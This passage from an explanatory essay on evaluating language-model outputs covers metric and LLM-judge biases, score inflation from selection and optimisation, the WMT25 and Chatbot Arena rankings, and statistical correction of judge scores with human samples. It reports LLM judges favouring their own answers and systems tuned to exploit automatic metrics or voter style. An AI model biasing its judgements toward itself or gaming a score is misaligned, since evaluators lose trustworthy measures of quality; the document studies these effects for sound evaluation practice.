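Trained metrics can have their own biases. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), AI systems translated Russian memes into English, sometimes using an analysis of the meme's meaning. On the meme passages, three neural metrics tended to rank the translations made with the analysis among the worst and those made without it among the best, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics gave higher scores to wording close to the Russian, which is often wrong for a joke. The study apparently had a single human evaluator, so the human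 ranking may partly reflect one person's taste.

### Judges scoring their own answers

An LLM judge that prefers its own answers gives its own model an unfair lead in any comparison. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall.

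The comparison slightly exaggerates the bias. Each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, and every position gained pushes the remaining seven down by an average of a seventh of a position. Allowing for this reduces the average from 1.22 positions to about 1.07. The bias may also come from consistent medical judgement rather than favouritism, since a model that judges that a symptom calls for a scan will recommend one, then mark down answers that don't.

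Findings from other studies differ on how common self-preference is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than other models', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. These gaps may reflect real differences in quality, since a strong model's answers deserve higher scores. Once the researchers controlled for other explanations, the apparent self-preference disappeared.

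Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to a request counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they designated one of two answers by other models and counted how often the judging model chose that one both times.

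| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A near-neutral result doesn't always mean the judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, so it had no consistent preference to measure.

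The method has two weaknesses. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, so a gap of less than 0.25 between two answers' scores is weak evidence that they are equally good. Three experts who sorted 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, most of them close calls.

The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general taste in style, as it is meant to. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them will choose its own list over another model's paragraphs. It will also choose a list over paragraphs when both come from other models, but the list will be the designated answer only half the time, so the baseline stays the same. The difference between the two figures therefore includes the judge's liking for the kind of answer it writes. This matters mainly to someone trying to correct the bias, since hiding which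 model wrote each answer would not remove a preference for style. It matters little when comparing systems, because the bias inflates the judge's own score whatever its cause. Yang, Hu and colleagues made the judge choose a winner separately on accuracy, clarity and three other criteria, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with a large bias.

### Whether a judge notices a change in meaning

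Tests for bias usually change something irrelevant and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge could pass all of them by never changing its verdict. The test that Chen and colleagues used on scientific claims therefore has two parts:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{only the wording changed})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the claim changed})$$

A good judge scores close to 1 on both $S$ and $R$. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and one that tosses a coin each time scores 0.5 on both. Neither number limits the other, so we can't infer how much a judge notices from how steady it is.

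Suppose a study supports the claim "the drug may reduce pain in adults with migraine." Changing "adults" to "people" makes the claim cover more cases, while deleting "may" makes it more certain. A judge should say that either edit takes the claim further than the evidence. The seven judges changed their verdict for 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it, or 31.9% overall. They noticed 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", more than twice their rate for deleted hedges.

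Their average steadiness of 94.5% is partly a result of the design. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. This makes the comparison fair, because a judge can't appear more sensitive just by changing its verdict more often.

| Judge | Same verdict after a harmless edit | Changed verdict when the claim changed | Same grade when asked again |
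|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |

The judge that detected the most was the least repeatable of the seven, so an evaluator choosing by repeatability would have picked judges that missed more.

The results concern only whether judges notice when a scientific claim overstates its evidence. A judge that misses a deleted "may" might still notice a wrong date. The seven judges were mostly small or low-cost models, so stronger ones may do better. The researchers also had to drop both kinds of harmless edit that added length, because annotators disagreed about whether the additions changed the claim, so the 94.5% doesn't show that the judges ignore padding.

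### Why choosing by a score inflates it

Developers often have a model write several answers and keep the one that a metric scores highest. That answer's score will usually overstate its quality. The score $M$ is quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, which includes everything in the score apart from quality, such as a consistent bias toward long answers. A high score can come from high quality or from a large positive error, and choosing the highest score favours both.

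If quality and error are unrelated and normally distributed, the expected gains from choosing the best of $N$ answers are

$$\text{gain in score} = c_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2} \qquad \text{gain in quality} = c_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $c_N$ is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for both.

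| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

In this example, half of each gain in score is a real gain in quality. In general, the real share is the square of the correlation between score and quality among the answers, so it falls to a quarter if the correlation is 0.5. Rescoring the chosen answer with the same metric won't reveal a consistent bias, and a second metric will reveal it only if it doesn't share that bias.

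Training a model to raise a score can distort the score more than selecting the model's highest-scoring answers does. Selection is limited to answers the model would have written anyway, whereas training can produce answers with far more of whatever the metric rewards. A metric that works on ordinary answers may fail on these, and quality can then fall as the score rises.

### WMT25's automatic and human rankings

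When the organisers of the 2025 translation competition published the preliminary automatic ranking, they warned that it might favour systems that used metrics to choose among candidate translations.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that humans later evaluated. Its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET and an LLM judge based on DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same judging method with other models. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, 2025) presents the system's better alignment with evaluation metrics as an advantage.

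The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on translation from English. In the automatic ranking, 1 is best. Professional translators gave the human scores, out of 100.

| Into | Shy, automatic | Gemini, automatic | Shy, human | Gemini, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
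| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

People scored Gemini higher in 14 of the 16 language pairs and Shy-hunyuan-MT higher in the other two, Chinese and Korean. The organisers think Shy-hunyuan-MT's training on metrics may explain the difference. They saw similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or selection.

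The automatic ranking exaggerated the tuned system's lead, but much of the system's quality was real, as the simple model of selection would predict. With only 7 billion parameters, it was the best entry in 10 language pairs among systems that had to be small and open.

In the most extreme case, Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 and Gemini 60.6. This gap has another explanation as well. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a fault that metrics without information about the target language would probably miss. The human scores also favour the LLM judge based on GPT-4.1 in its earlier conflict with MetricX.

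The human ranking is also open to question. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. When the researcher marked 40 Serbian documents again, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 85.8 and GPT-4.1 scored 82.8, but GPT-4.1 had led by 93.8 to 86.4 in the official scores for the same documents. Still, entrants could not train directly against the human scores, and Gemini led in many languages with different raters.

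### Metrics on unfamiliar material

A metric can also lose validity without anyone optimising against it, because the text it scores differs from the text its developers used. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that metrics trained on human scores did substantially worse on biomedical translations. The cause was not entirely clear from this and similar studies, because the raters and translation systems had often changed along with the subject matter.

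In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), six systems translated three kinds of English text into German, Korean and Chinese: news articles, European medical documents, and log entries by shift workers at chemical and pharmaceutical plants. Within each language, the same people rated all three kinds. The log entries were private company data, so no metric could have been trained on them.

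The metrics seemed to perform well on single translations, where at least one was always within about 0.05 of the agreement between two people. At the system level, agreement between people on the log entries reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.96 or more, while the metrics mostly stayed between 0.78 and 0.87. The ratings of single translations were noisy, which kept agreement between people low too and hid the metrics' weakness.

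For German translations of the medical documents, averaging the scores of pairs of raters raised human agreement on single translations from 0.53 to 0.63. Averaging four metrics, however, brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the metrics shared most of their errors. Combining several trained metrics may therefore add little to an evaluation.

The errors also affected which systems looked best. On the German medical documents, people rated the commercial translator DeepL well above the open model X-ALMA (standardised scores of 0.41 and −1.55). The trained metrics reversed the order, with −1.20 for DeepL and 0.34 for X-ALMA. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the metrics and open systems may share training data, or that developers may have tuned those systems to similar scores. They didn't find this reversal for Korean or Chinese, so the reversal may depend on this particular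 set of systems.

On the log entries, the trained metrics underestimated quality by 0.37 standardised points on average. XCOMET caught 80% of the text that people had marked as errors, but people had marked only 23% of the text it flagged. An LLM judge based on GPT-4o did not underestimate quality overall, though it also overrated X-ALMA on the German log entries.

The German raters were students with experience of language annotation, so two of them could have agreed on a rating because both missed the same mistake in the chemistry. Even so, their high agreement makes it unlikely that noisy ratings caused the metrics' poor results at the system level.

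### Optimising for human votes

Developers can optimise for human ratings too. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this when they compared models at the same level of rated quality. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than Command 52B, a model from the AI company Cohere, where two of the paper's three authors worked. A comparison of a few models can't show that preference training caused the difference, but the difference is what one would expect if raters reward confidence.

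Chatbot Arena, a more prominent case, is a website that ranks models publicly by votes. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the result they liked. It counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

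Testing many versions can raise a score through luck or through a real gain in popularity. If the scores of 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The real gain comes when the developer learns which style voters prefer and releases the version that has the most of it.

The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and its simulation of selective testing. They said that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find the versions people like best, and that released models keep collecting votes. New votes will bring down a score that was inflated by luck, but they can't correct for a style that voters consistently prefer, because the new voters will prefer it too.

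Llama 4's rankings show how large that second effect can be. In April 2025, an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on the Arena. The version Meta released to the public entered the ranking later, at about thirty-second. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. The two versions were different models, so the gap doesn't measure style alone, but users could learn little from the high ranking about the model they could download.

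Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model do well on similar requests. They trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of this data, and the largest amount raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. An LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't directly show how many more human votes the model would have won. It does show that a developer with Arena data can prepare a model for the kinds of request Arena visitors make, so a higher rank may partly reflect that preparation.

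## Combining the two, and choosing for a given decision

An evaluator can combine the two by having an automatic metric score every output and people rate a random sample. The sample then shows how far the metric's average is from the human average. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, worked out how to do this for generated text. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the method to any machine prediction and traced it to a technique that survey statisticians already used.

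### Correcting a metric with a random sample

Suppose an LLM judge scores 10,000 of an assistant's answers from 1 to 5, and the scores average 4.1. People rate another 200 answers, chosen at random, and their ratings average 3.6. The judge's scores for the same 200 average 4.0, which is 0.4 too high, so its 4.1 should be lowered to about 3.7.

With $\bar m_N$ for the metric's average on the large set, and $\bar m_n$ and $\bar y_n$ for the metric's and the people's averages on the small one, the corrected score is

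$$\hat\theta = \bar m_N - (\bar m_n - \bar y_n)$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction in brackets the rectifier. The 200 answers are a random sample, so the metric's bias is the same on average in both sets and cancels out, however large it is.

The correction has random error of its own, and a weak metric can add more noise than it removes. Chaganty and colleagues therefore gave the metric a weight, $\lambda$:

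$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

A weight of 0 leaves the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. The result is unbiased for any fixed weight. If single human ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_y$, metric scores have one of $\sigma_m$, and the two correlate at $\rho$ across outputs, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_m}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$$

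This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_m}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$. Putting that weight back into the formula shows how many human ratings would be equally precise without the metric:

$$n_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

The table applies this to 200 human ratings and 10,000 further outputs scored only by the metric. It assumes the human ratings and the metric's scores are equally spread out.

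| Correlation with single ratings | Equivalent ratings, weight of 1 | Equivalent ratings, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 141 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 909 | 971 |

At a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the metric's full score would lose the equivalent of 59 of the 200 ratings, while using the best weight would add the equivalent of 19. In the example, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, the best weight is 0.69 and the corrected average is 3.67 ± 0.10 at 95% confidence. The average is 3.60 ± 0.14 from the human ratings alone and 4.10 ± 0.02 from the judge alone. The judge's range is by far the narrowest, but it is almost certainly wrong.

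Scoring even more outputs with the metric adds little. At a correlation of 0.7, the 200 human ratings are as informative as 361 ratings without the metric if it scores 2,000 further outputs, 385 if it scores 10,000, and 392 if it scores an unlimited number. A better metric or more human ratings would help more.

The method depends on how the evaluator chooses the 200 answers. If people rate only the answers that the judge flagged, their ratings don't show how accurate the judge is on the rest. The evaluator also shouldn't use the same ratings to tune the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than on new ones. If developers later train the assistant to score well with the judge, the old correction no longer applies and people have to rate a new sample.

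### How much human work this saves

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and on answers to search questions, using about 10,000 human judgements and metrics such as ROUGE. It reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7–13%, partly because ROUGE gave low scores to many good answers. Of 1,455 different answers to the questions, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5.

The other reason was noise in the ratings. For the overall quality of summaries, differences between raters contributed as much variance as differences between summaries, so a single rating had a reliability of about 0.50. That limits a metric's correlation with single ratings to 0.71, and even a perfect metric could at most double the value of each rating. The 0.7 in the table is close to the best possible for raters like these.

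Asking people to correct each summary and measuring how much they edited it reduced this relative noise by about two-thirds, but it cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15. By the paper's variance figures, editing would require about a third fewer summaries for the same relative precision, which is not enough to offset the higher price. Chaganty and colleagues point out that the amount of editing is also a different construct from overall quality.

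Newer metrics save somewhat more ratings. Gao and colleagues applied the correction to comparisons between two translation systems, using the difference between the systems' scores on each text. The share of ratings saved is then roughly the square of the correlation between the differences in the metric's scores and the differences in the raters' scores. The table gives some of their results for English-to-German translation in 2022.

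| Metric | System-level correlation with raters | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL, trained on error marking | 0.953 | 15.5% |
| COMET-22 | 0.922 | 14.0% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 9.1% |
| YiSi-1 | 0.897 | 3.8% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 1.3% |

With the best of these metrics, 845 ratings are as good as 1,000 without it. COMET-20 was better than MetricX-XXL at predicting the systems' average scores but saved fewer ratings, because the savings depend on how well a metric predicts the raters' scores for each text. An evaluator who wants to correct a metric should therefore choose one based on its item-level results.

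The savings are small partly because, in the same data, the metrics predicted the difference between two translations less well (average correlation 0.227) than the score of either one (0.327). Having both systems translate the same texts was still well worth it, because using separate texts would have more than doubled the variance, with or without a metric.

The correction also prevents false confidence. When Gao and colleagues used the LLM judge GEMBA by itself, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. When corrected with the human sample, the intervals contained the gap about 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

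Very small samples need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 rated texts and no real difference between systems, the usual test on corrected scores wrongly found a difference in up to 12.3% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random to see what differences chance alone would produce.

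### When the judge is no better than the model

Correction is most attractive for a new model of unknown quality, but this is also where it saves the fewest human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for yes-or-no scores such as "correct" and "incorrect". If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is judging, an unbiased correction can at most double the effective size of a random sample of human labels. More verdicts from the judge don't raise this limit.

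A judge's agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how many human labels it can replace. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that catches 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones also agrees 90% of the time, but combining it with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 250 human labels would give alone. A judge that catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 right ones has the same agreement rate, but raises that figure to 360.

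Without a correction, a judge weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. This can happen on a test of yes-or-no questions where the judge's answers serve as the key. If two models each correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and some that it gets wrong, those extra correct answers are marked wrong, so the better model gets the lower score.

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the labels could be as useful as up to four times as many labels without a judge. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge scores a weak model. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found gains above twofold only when the strongest judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts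 increased the gains, and raised the gain for one other model slightly above twofold. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method for correcting several automatic scores against one another without any human labels. The method assumes that the scores' errors are independent once the features of each text are taken into account. The paper recommends using human labels instead when they are available and this assumption is doubtful. The assumption is often doubtful for LLM judges, because different models share many of their mistakes.

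### The panel still has to be the right one

All of these methods remove the metric's bias relative to the people who rated the sample, but they can't remove the people's own bias. If the raters in the example overlook factual errors in confident prose, the corrected score of 3.67 is an unbiased estimate of the score such raters would give all the answers while still overlooking those errors.

SummEval's experts and crowdworkers gave almost unrelated scores to the same summaries. An evaluator could use either panel's scores to correct an automatic judge and get a valid confidence interval for that panel's average, but could not tell from the statistics which average was closer to the quality of the summaries.

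*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that two correction methods gave better results, on average, than a small number of expert labels alone. It treated the expert labels as the truth, though it acknowledges that real ones can be noisy or unreliable. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore choose raters before working out how many ratings a metric could save. Two hundred ratings from suitable people are more useful than the equivalent of 385 from a panel that misses important errors.

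The five decisions below need different combinations of human ratings and automatic metrics. The cases and their inputs are invented. The sample sizes for detecting a difference allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference.

### A nightly check for regressions

A team changes its customer-service assistant every day and wants to know each morning whether the latest version is worse. The construct is the change in quality on a fixed set of requests, so a judge that is always somewhat too generous does little harm. Missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed fault reaches customers, while a false alarm takes an hour of a developer's time.

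For a team that tests its assistant every night, an automatic metric is the obvious choice. The team can run software tests on answers with a checkable result and use an LLM judge to pass or fail the rest. The judge's model version and instructions should stay the same, since changing either could change the verdicts even when the assistant hasn't changed. Nobody needs to rate the outputs each night, but a developer should read the ones whose verdict changed.

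Suppose the set has 500 requests, and 40 verdicts change in either direction by chance between two equally good versions. The number of failures will typically rise or fall by about six. If the alarm goes off at 13 extra failures, there will be a false alarm about once every six weeks. A real fault that adds 20 failures will trigger the alarm on the first night about 83% of the time. The team should compare each version with the last release instead of the previous night's version, because otherwise a slow decline of two failures a night would never trigger the alarm.

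The team needs human ratings when it replaces the underlying model, because the judge may score one model's style higher than another's. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave similar advice about BLEU. The team should also have people rate a random sample of 100 answers about once a month, to check that a rising score still means better answers.

METR's study of maintainers showed that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a programmer's approval of a coding assistant's work. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, accordingly grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. A team could run its tests every night and apply this stricter standard before each release.

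### Ranking two close systems

A company that translates technical manuals is deciding whether to replace system A with system B, which appears slightly better. The construct is accuracy on the company's own manuals, as professional translators would judge it. Switching takes months of work, so switching to a system that is no better would be the worse error.

Professional translators should mark errors in both systems' translations of the same passages, without knowing which system produced which. If the difference between the two scores for a passage has a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 8,100 passages. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 900, or about 770 if adding an automatic metric reduces the number needed by 15%. The company should decide before the study how large an improvement would justify the switch. If it would switch only for an improvement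 of at least 3 points and the study finds no clear difference, it can keep system A.

Both systems need metric scores and translator ratings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models with a corrected judge is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's errors may differ between them. For example, a judge might score system A 0.4 too high and system B 0.1 too high. Subtracting the average error of 0.25 from both scores would still leave A with a false advantage of 0.3.

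Some calculations show larger savings because they assume that the metric's error rates are already known. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) considered a metric that correctly classifies outputs as adequate or inadequate 70% of the time. They calculated that detecting a gap of 2 percentage points between two systems takes 5,000 human ratings, or 2,500 human ratings plus 10,000 automatic ones. But if half the outputs are adequate and the error rates have to be estimated from the same 2,500 human ratings, then by the earlier formula the combined ratings are only as informative as about 2,870 human ratings alone. The larger saving requires error rates that are known in advance and are the same for both systems, and an evaluator can rarely be sure of that.

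If the gap were wider, the company could rely on a metric alone, provided that neither system's developers had tuned it on a similar metric. With a dozen candidates, it could use a judge to find the best few and have the translators assess only those. The judge's bias would still matter. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama judge limited to 120 comparisons found 50% of the best candidates. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised this only to 51%, correcting for the judge's bias raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

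### A launch that depends on users' experience

A software company must decide whether to release a new version of its help assistant to all users. It wants to know whether users solve their problems, a form of experienced quality that neither a judge nor a hired panel can observe directly. Launching a worse assistant would be a more serious error than holding back a better one, since users who fail to get help may leave.

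The best evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. The company can ask each user a day later whether the problem is solved, and count how many contact support staff anyway. If 70% of users currently solve their problem, detecting a fall to 68% takes about 13,900 users in each group. Before the trial, an LLM judge and a few support specialists should look for serious faults, so that the company doesn't test a harmful version on its customers.

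An overall result can hide a loss for some users. If a tenth of all users are beginners, each group will contain about 1,390 of them, and the trial can reliably detect only a fall of about 6 points or more among beginners. If losing beginners would be especially damaging, the company should invite more of them into the trial and analyse them separately.

Users can also be satisfied with wrong advice, so specialists should check a random sample of the answers whatever the users report. A company with too few users for such a trial could have perhaps 100 of them work through realistic problems with each version. This would detect only large differences, but it would come closer to measuring the construct than asking crowdworkers which answer looks more helpful.

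A successful trial can also improve later evaluations. If the judge's scores predicted which users solved their problems, the company has some reason to use the judge to evaluate smaller changes. If they didn't, high agreement between the judge and a panel would give the company little reason to rely on the judge.

### Output that only experts can check

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines. The construct is whether a reply is correct and safe for the patient who asked. Approving a dangerous reply is much worse than rejecting a good one. Patients can say whether a reply is clear, but most can't tell whether it is correct.

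Two pharmacists should check each reply in the sample independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If each check takes ten minutes, 200 replies will take the first two about 67 hours between them. If 90% of the replies are acceptable, the estimate of that share will be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Adding a judge no more accurate than the model could at best reduce that margin to about 3 points.

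Estimating the rate of rare dangers takes a far larger sample. If the pharmacists find no dangerous reply among the 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies with no dangerous ones. The hospital probably can't afford to have that many rated, so it would be safer to have a pharmacist approve each reply before it is sent. Software can check whatever is easy to verify in every reply, such as whether a dose matches an official table.

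Two recent OpenAI benchmarks use experts differently. For *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a model checks each new answer against those criteria. This makes it cheap to test another model, but the criteria can miss faults the physicians didn't foresee. For *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. They can notice unexpected faults, but testing each new model means paying them again.

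*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, describes the same difficulty. Its evaluators could not easily extend the results to newer models without repeating the whole study, because they would lose access to the original experts and another group would give different numbers. A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping the pharmacists' reasons as well as their verdicts, and by having any new panel rate some of the old replies.

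How well an automatic judge can stand in for experts varies with the task. On *GDPval*, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts had judged better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and about 50% for guessing. If each of the two possible answers is correct equally often, a judge with 60% accuracy has a correlation of 0.2 with the labels and would reduce the number of expert labels needed by only about 4%. For judgements like these, an evaluator should spend the money on experts.

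The hospital could rely more on a judge that passed the Alternative Annotator Test on the hospital's own replies, with pharmacists as the raters. But a pass would justify replacing only one pharmacist among several, and it would be weak evidence about rare dangers unless the test included enough of them.

### Matters of taste

A company that makes a writing assistant is choosing a default style for condolence messages, either warm and detailed or short and plain. Neither style may be better for everyone, so the construct to measure is how preferences are distributed among the people who will receive the messages. The worse error is to choose the style with the higher average rating and upset a large minority.

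The raters should come from the groups who will receive the messages, and the company should record relevant characteristics such as age or first language. It could write both versions for 40 situations and ask 200 people to choose between them in five situations each. That gives 25 choices per situation, enough to estimate the share of people who prefer each version, to within about 20 percentage points. Collecting the same 1,000 choices from ten people would cost about the same but would reflect only those ten people's tastes.

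If two groups of 100 people split 60–40 and 40–60, their results would be nearly three standard errors apart, even if every person gave the same answer all five times. The company should also ask whether either version would be offensive, because a choice between two versions can't show that.

An LLM judge can check that both versions contain the same facts, and it may help find situations in which people are likely to disagree, but its own preference shouldn't count as a vote. If both groups prefer the same style and few people dislike it, the company can use it as the default and track it with an ordinary average. If the groups differ, the company would probably do better to let the writer choose.

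### What to report

Readers can't judge a score without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, grouped into five cards. The first two cover the context and the criteria, including who will use the results, what the criteria leave out and whether the property should be evaluated at all. Evaluators are meant to answer these before choosing a judge, so that the judge's abilities don't determine what the evaluation measures.

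The third card covers a pilot study. The evaluator tries the judge on a small set that includes random and difficult cases, tests its validity and reliability, and records every model and prompt tried, since the best of many can score well by chance. The fourth card records the exact model version, the date, the settings, the full prompt and how the final score was calculated. The fifth covers how the evaluator checked the scores, whether the results hold within subgroups, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

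Chehbouni and colleagues also object to treating a judge as validated just because it did well in an earlier study. A judge whose ratings matched human ratings of news summaries needs a new check before anyone uses it on medical summaries. The cards draw on a review of good practice, but the paper doesn't test whether using them leads to better evaluations. Answering 45 questions for every nightly run would be excessive, but a team could answer them once and update the answers when something changes.

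A report that gives a corrected score should include some further details. For the assistant in the first example, it should give the corrected average of 3.67 and its range of 3.57 to 3.77, along with the judge's uncorrected 4.1 and the human raters' 3.6. It should state that the result used human ratings of 200 answers and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge, that the two kinds of score correlated at 0.7, and how the evaluator chose the 200 answers. It should also describe the raters and the question they answered, because the corrected score estimates their opinion.
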